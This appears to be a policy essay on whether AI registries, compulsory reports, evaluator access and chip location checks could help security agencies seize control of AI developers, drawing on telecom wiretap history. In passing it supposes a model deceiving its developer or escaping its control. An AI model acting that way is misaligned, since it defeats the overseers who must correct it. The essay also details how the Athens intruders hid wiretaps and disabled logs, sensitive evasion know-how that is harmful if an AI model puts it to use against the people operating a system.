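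In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Loesel (2026) treats the Chinese registry as a warning to the United States. He says officials came to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel is campaigning against licensing, but Sheehan's account supports him on how the registry changed. The 2023 rules probably made the change easy because a company needed the regulator to accept its assessment. An official who disliked a product could keep asking for more evidence instead of forbidding it.

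China's registry therefore supports the claim that a registration requirement can become an approval requirement without a new law that calls it one. It is weaker evidence that registration makes developers easier to commandeer, because the same regulator ran the registry throughout and could already order websites and apps offline. Security officials did not have to take the system over later either, because the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued the 2022 rules on AI-generated media, as Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* notes. The registry also gives officials little information about what laboratories are doing, because the generative AI rules exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. Officials therefore gain control over what people can use, but much less over what a developer trains.

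A New York official could try the same method with the state's list of developers, adding questions to the form and treating every answer as incomplete, but would have far less to threaten a company with. A Chinese firm without approval loses access to its home market, while New York's stated penalty is little more than a small daily fine. An American developer can also sue or complain to the press with much less risk than a Chinese company would face. New York's list would look much more like China's if legislators raised the penalty to a ban on operating and courts stopped reviewing the regulator's demands.

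### Few developers, many users

A register helps an agency most when its targets are numerous and hard to find. Suppose the agency wants to control *n* firms, already knows a share *k* of them, and must spend *f* to find each of the others. A complete register then saves *n*(1 − *k*)*f*. If there are ten frontier developers and the agency knows them all, the register saves nothing. If there are 4,000 firms and the agency knows a tenth of them, the register saves the cost of 3,600 searches. These numbers are invented, but the Spanish governor's calculations in the Philippines followed the same logic, because a register of a whole population could repay its cost several times over each year.

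Frontier developers are at the low end of this scale. Loesel writes that many of the other leading laboratories joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the Commerce Department's voluntary testing in May 2026. The federal government had no register of developers in force, but it evidently knew which ones to ask. New York and Illinois will list only large developers, so the firms on their registers will already be well known.

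For these firms, the legal status that comes with registration matters more than the list of names. As with Scott's cadastral maps, an entry can create a duty as well as record a fact. When the European Commission designates a model, for example, the provider takes on new duties, and the Commission can later restrict the model's sale. An agency that wanted to command a well-known developer would value the power to restrict sales but have little use for the list.

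The best-known developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also easy to find because companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish under their own names. The people who download, alter and host those models are much more scattered and harder to find. European rules mostly do not cover them. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the model's provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. China's full filing, by contrast, covers fine-tuned and independently hosted models that serve the public.

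A register like China's would make it easier for a government to withdraw an open model from these users, because it would show officials which companies to order to stop. It would not cover private copies. It would also do little to help the government direct the companies' work, since directing thousands of small firms takes a large staff even when officials have all their addresses. Scattered users therefore have more reason to fear a ban than being forced to work for the government.

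Small laboratories are more exposed than large ones, though current thresholds exempt most of them from registration. If one of them found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, a register with a low threshold might give a security agency its name, owners and contact person before the discovery became public. The agency would also find a small laboratory easier to coerce. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's demands and survive the dispute, but a company of ten people might not be able to pay its lawyers for long. Catching dangerous newcomers is a reasonable aim for a safety regulator, but lowering the threshold to do so would increase this risk.

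Cloud customers, who rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are probably the most numerous group. A government register of them would be large and revealing, but the cloud companies already hold most of the same information in their account, payment and usage records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A rule like that gives the government private records that an agency would otherwise have to demand from one company at a time. This would save little effort because so few companies hold the records, whereas the German occupiers had to collect theirs from more than a thousand town halls.

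## What would regulators' reports tell intelligence agencies that they do not already know?

A regulator's files would make a takeover easier only if they held information that security agencies could not get with less effort elsewhere. Agencies can read what companies publish, buy satellite photographs, test models under voluntary agreements, and use models under contract. A regulator's files are valuable to them largely because they generally may not spy on American companies.

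### Limits on spying at home

The main rules come from *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and President George W. Bush revised in 2008. They protect "United States persons", a term that covers any company incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore count as US persons, as American citizens do. The *Civil Liberties and Privacy Information Paper* (2008) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, calls the definition "expansive".

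Under the order, an intelligence agency may keep information about such a company if the information is public or the company consents. It may also collect foreign intelligence that involves the company, such as a foreign government's plan to steal its models. The FBI is mainly responsible for this work inside the United States. Other agencies may do it when they seek significant foreign intelligence, but not to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, such as an American company's training run in Texas.

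The rules for covert methods are tighter. Before an agency uses a wiretap or search that would need a warrant in a criminal case, the attorney general must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Electronic surveillance must also follow the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. An intelligence officer may secretly join a company only under procedures that the attorney general has approved and, with narrow exceptions, may not join in order to influence its work.

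Section 702, the best-known part of FISA, lets the government compel American phone and internet companies to provide access to the communications of foreigners abroad (Grayer, 2026, *FISA*). It has nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). If an engineer at an American laboratory writes to one of them, the government may obtain the message, and agents can search for it without a warrant. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Messages gathered this way might reveal a laboratory's dealings with a foreign customer, but they would be a haphazard way to learn about its next model.

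These limits have weak spots. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company can't sue under it. *Executive Order 12333*, by the privacy group EPIC, quotes the secrecy specialist Steven Aftergood on the agencies: "If they deviated from their own rules, how would it be discovered?" EPIC also describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, used the order to justify intercepting unencrypted traffic between data centres at Yahoo and at Google, which now builds frontier models.

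One clause on information sharing matters more to the takeover objection than these prohibitions do. It requires the head of every federal department to give the Director of National Intelligence access to information relevant to national security, unless a law, the president or the attorney general excludes it. The NSA may not spy on a developer to learn about its next training run, but if the developer had to report that run to the Commerce Department, the director could ask Commerce for the report. Intelligence agencies could then lawfully obtain information that they may not collect themselves, though they would still have to follow their procedures for handling information about US persons.

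The clause does not bind state regulators, which receive most of the American reports today. The European Commission's AI Office also receives detailed accounts of incidents at American companies. It would probably be a permissible target, because the order defines foreign intelligence to include the activities of foreign governments and organisations. But an agency that wanted those accounts in order to learn about the companies would again be subject to the rules on US persons. It is not publicly known how government lawyers would resolve this conflict.

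### What developers already share

The NSA has had an office for AI security since 2023. SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center* reported that General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA staff work with private companies. The agency has since renamed the office, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. The head of the collaboration centre told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with leading AI companies so that the companies could act on what the NSA knew about foreign attackers.

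Much of what the NSA publishes on AI is advice or warnings. In April 2024 it issued guidance for defence bodies and contractors that run AI systems built by others. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Agencies can learn about such campaigns by watching the attackers, although the American companies may have supplied some of the evidence for the warning.

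The centre may also learn from the companies it helps, because they have to show it their defences. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the NSA to work with industry through the centre on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this could include joint testing and research.

The Commerce Department's testing centre probably gives security agencies more information than regulators' reports would. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the centre test models before release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. The newer agreements allow testing in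 classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST lists the NSA and the Defense Department among the members of the centre's national-security taskforce.

Intelligence agencies also work with models directly. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) quotes an anonymous official who described a joint exercise in which Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government computers within hours. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

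### How much each report would add

The table rates how much a regulator's reports would add to these sources. "Low" means agencies can learn nearly as much without the report, "moderate" means it would fill gaps for some companies, and "high" means they have no other routine and lawful source. The middle column covers the state and European duties described earlier. The last column is for a hypothetical federal agency that received everything President Biden's scheme asked for, incident reports as full as Europe's, and the location of model weights. The ratings are judgements because much of what intelligence agencies hold is secret.

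| Item | Current duties | Fuller federal scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Low | Moderate |
| Location and power of data centres | Not collected | Low for large sites, moderate for small ones |
| Capability test results | Low | Low for companies that share models, moderate for others |
| Incidents | Moderate | High |
| Security practices | Low | Moderate |
| Undisclosed models used inside a company | High | High |
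| Where model weights are kept | Not collected | High |

### Data centres and training runs

Large data centres are hard to hide. The research institute Epoch AI tracks 96 that run AI chips, with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of computing power, and publishes the owner, location and estimated capacity of the largest. The site at the top of its list, in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts. Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it.

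Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders arrive at such figures. AI chips give off so much heat that most sites need rows of large fans outdoors. Analysts count the fans in satellite photographs, estimate how much heat they can remove and work out how much power the chips inside must use. They then estimate the number of chips from the power and the likely type of chip. They can check their results against local permits for diesel generators and cooling equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from the fans, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI believes that about four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

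An agency can buy the same photographs. It could also buy a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a model partly based on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A regulator's exact figure for a site as large as New Carlisle would therefore add little.

Smaller sites are harder to find. By Epoch AI's measure, a cluster at the Biden order's reporting threshold would hold about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster would draw between 43 and 64 megawatts, judging by the ratio of power to computing at New Carlisle and at Colossus 2, a very large site in Memphis. Epoch AI says that there are many data centres below 100 megawatts and that its methods are more likely to find large ones. It estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible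 range of 30 to 79 percent. Compulsory reports would have revealed some clusters that its analysts miss.

A site's capacity puts only a loose limit on the size of a training run. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips. At full theoretical speed it could perform 10^26 operations in about thirteen hours, and 1.7 × 10^28 in ninety days. Someone looking at photographs can't tell where between those figures a run falls, or whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI says that agreements over who uses a site are often secret.

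Cloud companies know a lot about their customers' work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that a cloud company could probably use ordinary billing and technical records to tell a large training run from other work and estimate the computing power it used. The records could not show what data a customer trained on or which tests it ran. An agency would need the cloud company's cooperation or a legal order to see them. Some developers, such as Google, run their own data centres, so no outside supplier holds this information about them.

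Current reporting duties reveal little beyond the crossing of a threshold, so they do not fill the gap in what intelligence agencies know about planned training runs. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have revealed those runs in advance. Photographs of a half-built data centre also give some warning, but they don't show what its tenant plans to train.

### Tests, incidents and security practices

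Developers usually publish the main results of their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The government's own testing supplements these cards for the five companies with agreements. Compulsory reports would add the most information about companies without agreements. The White House has excluded open-weight models from its newer voluntary testing programme, but agencies can download them after release and test them without permission. A report on an open-weight model would therefore help only in the weeks or months before its release.

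The value of an incident report depends on who caused the incident. If foreign hackers steal a model, an intelligence agency watching them may find out before the victim does. American companies listed on a stock exchange must also tell investors about serious cyberattacks. But if a model deceives its developer or escapes the developer's control during internal work, there may be no foreign power involved, and intelligence agencies would then have no lawful reason to be looking. They would depend on the company or an employee to tell them. The states' short reports would cover only part of what happened, but reports as full as Europe's, sent to a federal agency, would contain much that intelligence agencies could not collect themselves.

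An agency that wanted to get into a company's systems without permission would find descriptions of the company's security most useful. Published safety frameworks describe security in general terms. Companies that sell to the government have to reveal more. OpenAI, for example, offers GPT-5.6 models to federal customers through a service that has passed FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud products. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the voluntary review to face "more probing questions" about how they build and test their models. A compulsory federal report would require companies that decline the voluntary review to answer such questions too.

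### Models and weights inside the company

Regulators' reports would give intelligence agencies the most new information about models that a developer uses only for its own work. Satellites cannot show these models, and companies usually publish system cards only at release. The voluntary programme covers models headed for release, so it would miss one that never leaves the company. The Commerce Department's centre has tested unreleased models, but under a voluntary agreement the developer can choose which ones to offer.

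The only routine reports that American law requires on AI models used internally are the periodic risk summaries that developers give to states, which New York may share with other agencies. These are of limited use to a security agency because a developer can summarise a risk without explaining how its model works. But the agency could still learn from them that a model exists, which it has to know before it can decide what the company may build or withhold.

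No current law requires a company to tell a regulator where it keeps its model weights, and a photograph of a building can't show whether a particular model is stored there. A list of locations would be long and change often for a model that serves customers around the world. But if an unreleased model were stored in only one or two places, an agency could use the list to find the weights and seize or copy them.

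An agency that runs a model on its own computers may not need regulators' reports. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's service or running a version inside a government environment. During an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. With its own copy of the weights, the NSA could probably have kept the model running.

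### Compelled answers and unwilling companies

Defenders of the takeover objection can answer that an official record is more useful than a collection of estimates, which can be badly wrong. Epoch AI once calculated that a Microsoft building in Wisconsin used 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for its size, because its analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. A company that knowingly lies to a federal agency can face prosecution, and officials could use its signed answers in court. Regular answers to the same questions would also let officials compare companies and notice if one was suddenly pulling ahead.

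More precise information does little for an agency that wants to control a company it already knows, so the fact that the reports are compulsory matters more. Most of the low ratings assume that companies keep cooperating, but an agency would have little reason to take over a company that did whatever it asked. It is better to compare the reports with what agencies could learn about a company that had stopped talking to them. Anthropic, for example, is suing the government over its designation as a supply-chain risk. It could withdraw from voluntary testing at any time, but it could not lawfully stop filing compulsory reports. For a company in that position, test results and security practices under a fuller federal scheme would deserve a high rating.

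An unwilling company can also write unhelpful reports. The states accept very brief incident reports, and a developer's lawyers could keep its risk summaries vague. Whoever later took control would learn more from a regulator that could ask follow-up questions, as the Commerce Department's proposed rule would have allowed.

Compulsory reports might also be security agencies' only information about companies with no government contracts or testing agreements. Current laws limit this effect because the heavier duties fall only on large developers, most of which already deal with the government in some way.

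### Where the record is secret

Nobody outside the government can fully check these ratings. Kosiba did not say which models the NSA uses, which companies it is talking to or whether any of them has given it an unreleased system. The tests that decide which models the voluntary programme covers are classified. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a lawsuit against federal agencies that have disclosed very little about how they test frontier models. Surveillance methods are also partly secret. Grayer notes that in 2023 a federal oversight board referred to a "highly sensitive technique" that the government had first authorised under Section 702 the year before.

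The missing facts could raise or lower the ratings. If developers already show the NSA their internal models, it would learn little from the state summaries, and the strongest entry in the table would deserve a lower rating. But Kosiba's remarks did not establish that companies had begun to submit models through the voluntary programme. If few do, compulsory reports would add more than the agreements announced so far suggest.

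## What happened when police access was built into telephone networks?

Regulators' reports could give a security agency information about AI developers, but evaluators' accounts and testing interfaces could give it access to the developers' systems. Telephone companies have more than thirty years of experience with lawful intercept, the access for authorised government wiretaps that they must build into their networks.

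### The American wiretap law

Police once tapped a phone by attaching equipment to the line that served it. Digital switches, mobile phones and call forwarding made this harder, and the FBI warned Congress that it could lose the ability to carry out court-approved wiretaps. In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which gave carriers four years to make their networks ready for wiretaps.

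The U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements* lists what a carrier's equipment must be able to do:

- Pick out one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without intercepting anyone else's.
- Give the government information that identifies calls, such as the numbers a subscriber dials.
- Deliver both in a form that the government can send to its own premises.
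- Do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other customers' privacy and keeping the wiretap secret.

The attorney general had to estimate how many wiretaps agencies might run at once, so that carriers could provide enough capacity.

CALEA also bars law enforcement agencies from requiring a particular design or stopping a carrier from adopting a new service. Carriers can comply by following standards written by their own industry, according to the Federal Communications Commission's rule *Assistance capability requirements* (2020). The law does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

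CALEA gave police no new right to wiretap, and they still needed a court order or other lawful authority, usually under the Wiretap Act of 1968 or FISA. CALEA also requires a carrier employee to take part in activating any wiretap on the carrier's switching premises, so police cannot turn one on from their offices.

CALEA's history is better evidence of what happens to access after companies have built it than of security agencies taking over a civilian system. The FBI asked for the law, and its emergency clause refers to FISA, so Congress expected intelligence investigators to use the same equipment as the police.

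In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to some internet services without a new act of Congress, after requests from the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. CALEA exempts "information services", but it also lets the commission cover a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. The FCC used that clause to cover companies that provide broadband over their own facilities, and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. It gave them until May 2007 to comply.

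Universities and civil liberties groups objected that broadband was an information service. The FCC had classified broadband over telephone lines as an information service under a different law the same day it extended CALEA. A federal appeals court upheld the extension 2–1 in 2006, reasoning that the two laws defined their terms differently.

### The wiretapping of the Greek government

In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, to listen to the prime minister's calls. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the operation from parliamentary testimony and technical records.

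Vodafone's telephone switches came from the Swedish company Ericsson, which divided wiretapping between two programs. One copied a target's calls and sent the copy to the police. The operator's staff used the other, a management program, to enter each wiretap after receiving a warrant. An auditor could compare these entries with the wiretaps actually running, and any wiretap without a matching entry would look suspicious.

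Vodafone had not bought the management program, but when it upgraded its switches in early 2003, the new software included the copying program. The network could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone's staff lacked the usual tools for ordering and checking taps.

The intruders registered their first mobile phones for the operation in June 2004. Between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics, they installed their own code in three of Vodafone's switching centres, and in a fourth in October. They changed 29 blocks of the switches' software while the network was running. The new code started wiretaps directly, kept the list of targets in a hidden part of memory and did not appear in the list of running programs. Typing six spaces after certain harmless commands turned off the activity log.

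When a target made or received a call, the switch sent a copy to one of the intruders' phones, where someone could listen to it or record it. The intruders also received text messages showing where the call was taking place. They tapped about 100 phones. Besides Prime Minister Costas Karamanlis and his wife, the targets included the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the American embassy.

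The intruders gave themselves away by updating their code on 24 January 2005. The update stopped some text messages from getting through, which triggered an automatic error report, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in stored copies of the switch's memory. They reconstructed the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code and alerted Vodafone on 4 March.

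Vodafone's chief executive had the code removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. That July the company wiped access logs during a server upgrade and destroyed the visitors' book for one of the buildings. A Greek privacy authority fined it €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not identify the culprits in 2007. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the American embassy, but the warrant does not prove that an American agency was responsible.

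Spinellis noted on his blog that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both thought the case showed that built-in wiretapping functions attract abuse. The existing copying program saved the intruders much of the work of writing one, but they still needed rare expertise in Ericsson's software. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure. Vodafone might have noticed the taps sooner if it had installed the management program and regularly checked it against the switches, though the intruders' code also hid the tapped numbers from the switch's official list.

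The Greek decree on how to carry out lawful intercepts took effect on 10 March 2005, seven months after the tapping began. A routine software upgrade had given Vodafone the ability to tap calls before those rules applied. Other companies can acquire access functions the same way if a supplier builds them for one market and ships the same product elsewhere.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers had broken into major telephone and internet companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon, which they blamed on the Chinese government. CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* names Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen among nine companies the hackers targeted. Jacobs reports in *FCC rolls back plan to make cybersecurity a legal duty* that investigators estimate the hackers penetrated more than 200 American providers. The larger number probably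 includes many smaller firms.

The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network. According to a government advisory quoted in Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025), they altered routers to keep long-term access and used trusted connections to move into other networks. Another suspected way in was SS7, an old system through which phone networks exchange instructions. But two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not use it to break in, and one said they had used it for early scouting (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*).

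In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers had reached systems that carriers use to answer court-ordered wiretap requests. The following month, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. The targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for president and vice-president.

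Information about court orders could be especially useful to a foreign intelligence service, because it might show which of its agents the FBI was watching. The hackers seem to have entered through weaknesses in ordinary network equipment and found the wiretap information once inside. The public evidence does not show that they got in through the wiretap systems. Without CALEA, they could still have stolen call records.

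In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, the FCC ruled that CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception. It also proposed detailed rules for managing the risk. In November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission revoked the ruling and withdrew the proposal by two votes to one. Jacobs reports that Carr argued the earlier commission had turned a law about wiretaps into a general cybersecurity law. The majority preferred voluntary measures, including better separation of wiretap systems from the rest of the network.

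The voluntary approach has left outsiders with little to check. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that AT&T and Verizon had refused to give her security reviews of their networks. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators proposed voluntary standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Two months later, Bloomberg and Reuters obtained a 2022 report commissioned by CISA that warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA had withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards before the Salt Typhoon attack.

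Carriers must still provide wiretaps under a lawful order and control who can activate them. But the government has dropped its attempt to use the same law to make carriers secure the whole network around the wiretap equipment. A legislature could create a similar gap if it required AI developers to give evaluators access but left the security of that access to a later rule.

### The NSA and AT&T

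The NSA obtained far more from AT&T than CALEA's wiretap system was designed to provide. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company had installed splitters on fibre-optic cables in a San Francisco building. The splitters divided the light in the cables to send a complete copy of the traffic to a locked room. Klein said the only technician he knew to have access had NSA clearance.

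In 2015 The New York Times and ProPublica described a partnership between the NSA and AT&T that dated from 1985. They relied on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents referred to the company only by a code name, and the reporters identified it as AT&T from other details. They reported that AT&T had installed surveillance equipment in at least 17 of its American internet hubs, and that in 2011 it began giving the NSA more than 1.1 billion domestic mobile calling records a day. One document praised the company's "extreme willingness to help".

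CALEA's equipment isolates one subscriber's communications under a legal order. The NSA wanted traffic and records in bulk, and it got them through a cooperative company using separate equipment. The splitters would have worked just as well without CALEA. The case therefore weakens the claim that built-in access is decisive for a security agency, at least when a company is willing to help.

USA Today reported in 2006 that another carrier, Qwest, had refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because it doubted the request was legal. CALEA still required Qwest to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, but not to hand over records in bulk without an order. A narrowly written access law can give a reluctant company a reason to refuse requests that go beyond it.

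Congress weakened that protection in 2008, when it granted legal immunity to companies that had helped with the NSA's warrantless surveillance after the September 2001 attacks. The courts dismissed customers' lawsuits against AT&T. A company that faces a similar request in a future emergency might reasonably expect Congress to protect it if it agrees.

### Britain's secret notices

Britain has gone further than the United States in requiring companies to preserve government access. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the technical means to carry out warrants. A judge must approve the notice, and officials still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain anyone's data. Companies generally may not confirm that they have received a notice, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret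 UK Government Backdoor Order*.

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the encryption keys for iCloud files and backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court orders it to. CALEA would not force an American carrier to undo encryption when it has no key, but a government can use a technical capability notice to challenge the design of such a service.

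The home secretary served Apple with a notice in January 2025, according to a Washington Post report in February. Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain that month. Apple keeps the keys to those users' backups and can hand over their data in response to a valid legal request. A hacker who broke into its systems might also reach data that the feature would have protected.

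The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), which hears complaints about British surveillance, describes the dispute that followed. Apple challenged the government in early 2025. The Home Office wanted to keep even the case's existence secret, but in April the tribunal let the public know who the parties were and which power was in dispute. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued another order in September. According to IBTimes UK, the reported order applies only to British users.

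The tribunal dismissed Apple's original claim because circumstances had changed, and the company brought another in July 2026. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that the government may not order interception outside Britain, that the act does not let it dictate which security features a company offers, and that the government failed to consult Apple properly. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty have a related case.

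On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government could not keep refusing to confirm or deny the notice, and stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The judges did not decide whether the notice was lawful. The hearing on that question should take place in the first half of 2027. The notice's exact wording remains secret. A government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep its existing ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems.

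Apple's response also shows how a company can resist without openly breaking the law. It withdrew a feature from one country instead of building a way around its encryption for everyone. American officials put pressure on Britain too, and a British company could not have counted on that help. An AI developer could similarly keep a model out of a country whose access rules it rejected, but the choice would be harder if the rules came from the country where it trained its models.

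### What the telephone cases imply for the takeover objection

The law can widen the scope of access. The FCC extended CALEA from telephone companies to broadband without asking Congress, and Britain's act lets the government impose technical duties on companies such as Apple. This supports the critics' fear that an access rule for a few AI developers could later cover more firms or more kinds of model. But the expansion in American law has had limits. The FBI spent years asking for a way into encrypted internet services, and in 2015 the Obama administration decided not to seek a law requiring one. Carriers are also still exempt from having to decrypt what customers encrypt themselves.

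Outsiders can exploit access that companies build for the government. The Greek case is strong evidence of this because the intruders used the wiretap software itself. Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence because the hackers seem to have entered by other routes, although the wiretap information increased the damage. Critics can cite both cases to argue that built-in access is dangerous. But neither shows the government's own security agencies taking over a civilian regulator's system, so critics need other evidence that built-in access makes a domestic takeover more likely.

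Intelligence agencies also do not depend on the official access system. AT&T gave the NSA much more than CALEA required. Similarly, a security agency already supplied by a cooperative AI developer would gain little from a civilian evaluator's access. As with compulsory reports, legal access matters most when a company resists, as Apple did.

Access to information falls short of a takeover. CALEA lets the police hear a subscriber's calls but not decide which services a carrier sells. Technical capability notices come closer to control because they can affect how a company designs a product. An AI law requiring developers to keep their models open to inspection would give officials some of the same influence if a developer had to redesign its systems to comply.

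### Which forms of AI oversight resemble lawful intercept?

Standing access to AI laboratories is the closest equivalent to police access built into telephone networks. If a civilian institute has permanent accounts inside a developer, someone else could use them, even between tests. A security agency might obtain them through an order to the institute, or a hacker could steal an evaluator's password. Permission to read test results is much less dangerous than permission to copy model weights, because anyone who copied the weights could keep using the model after the developer closed the account.

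Remote access to a model through an interface also resembles lawful intercept. A hacker with a government evaluator's credentials could use a version with reduced safeguards to look for weaknesses in other people's computers. But the hacker could not use the interface to retrain the model or block its release. Unlike a wiretap, this access also normally doesn't reveal what the public has asked the model, because evaluators send it their own test questions.

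European law allows deeper access, but only to evaluate a particular model, so the AI Office's power is more like a search than a standing connection. The risk would grow if developers left testing interfaces running between evaluations to save time. Controls built into AI chips could create a similar opening in hardware.

Periodic reports have little in common with lawful intercept. Someone who stole a state regulator's risk summaries would learn what developers had written up to that date but would gain no connection to their models. Model registries are also only records. A detailed incident report could still help a hacker if it described an unfixed weakness. Illinois's future auditors will have more access than a report gives, but not standing access, since developers can keep the documents on their own premises.

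The telephone cases also suggest ways to make laboratory access safer. A developer's employee could open and close each testing session, much as CALEA requires a carrier's employee to take part in starting a wiretap. The developer could regularly compare the sessions it approved with those its servers recorded. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend keeping records on a separate computer, so that intruders who control the main system cannot alter them.

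These precautions would work better against hackers than against a government that could order employees to cooperate. They could still make that cooperation harder to keep secret, because more people would know about it. Klein learned of the room in San Francisco because his job included connecting the cables that fed it.

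## Could chip location checks become a kill switch?

A government could also build access into the chips that train AI models, as it did with telephone networks. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring that advanced American AI chips sold abroad include a way to detect whether anyone has diverted them to countries such as China. One way is location verification, which checks where a chip is, usually by measuring how fast it answers a signal. The check only produces a report, but critics fear that the same equipment could later support a kill switch, which would let someone other than the owner turn a chip off remotely.

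### How a chip can show where it is

Each chip needs its own private key, a secret number that its maker stores inside it. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and a server with the matching public key can tell which chip signed them. The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
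3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from the right chip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer.
4. The server turns the delay into a maximum distance.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in empty space and about 200 through optical fibre. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal travels *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most *v* × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres away. A one-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within about 100 kilometres by fibre. A smuggler might use a faster route, such as a microwave link, so the limit for any route is about 150 kilometres. The real distance will be shorter because the chip spends part of that millisecond signing.

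A quick reply is strong evidence that a chip's signing key is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves little because congestion and indirect cables also add delay. Suppose a company has promised to keep its chips in Singapore. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 17 milliseconds on any path, or 26 by fibre. An answer in five milliseconds would put the chip within 750 kilometres and rule out China. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city within about 0.9 milliseconds to show it was not in China. Signing alone may take longer than that, in which case the test would work only if engineers knew the signing time well enough to subtract it.

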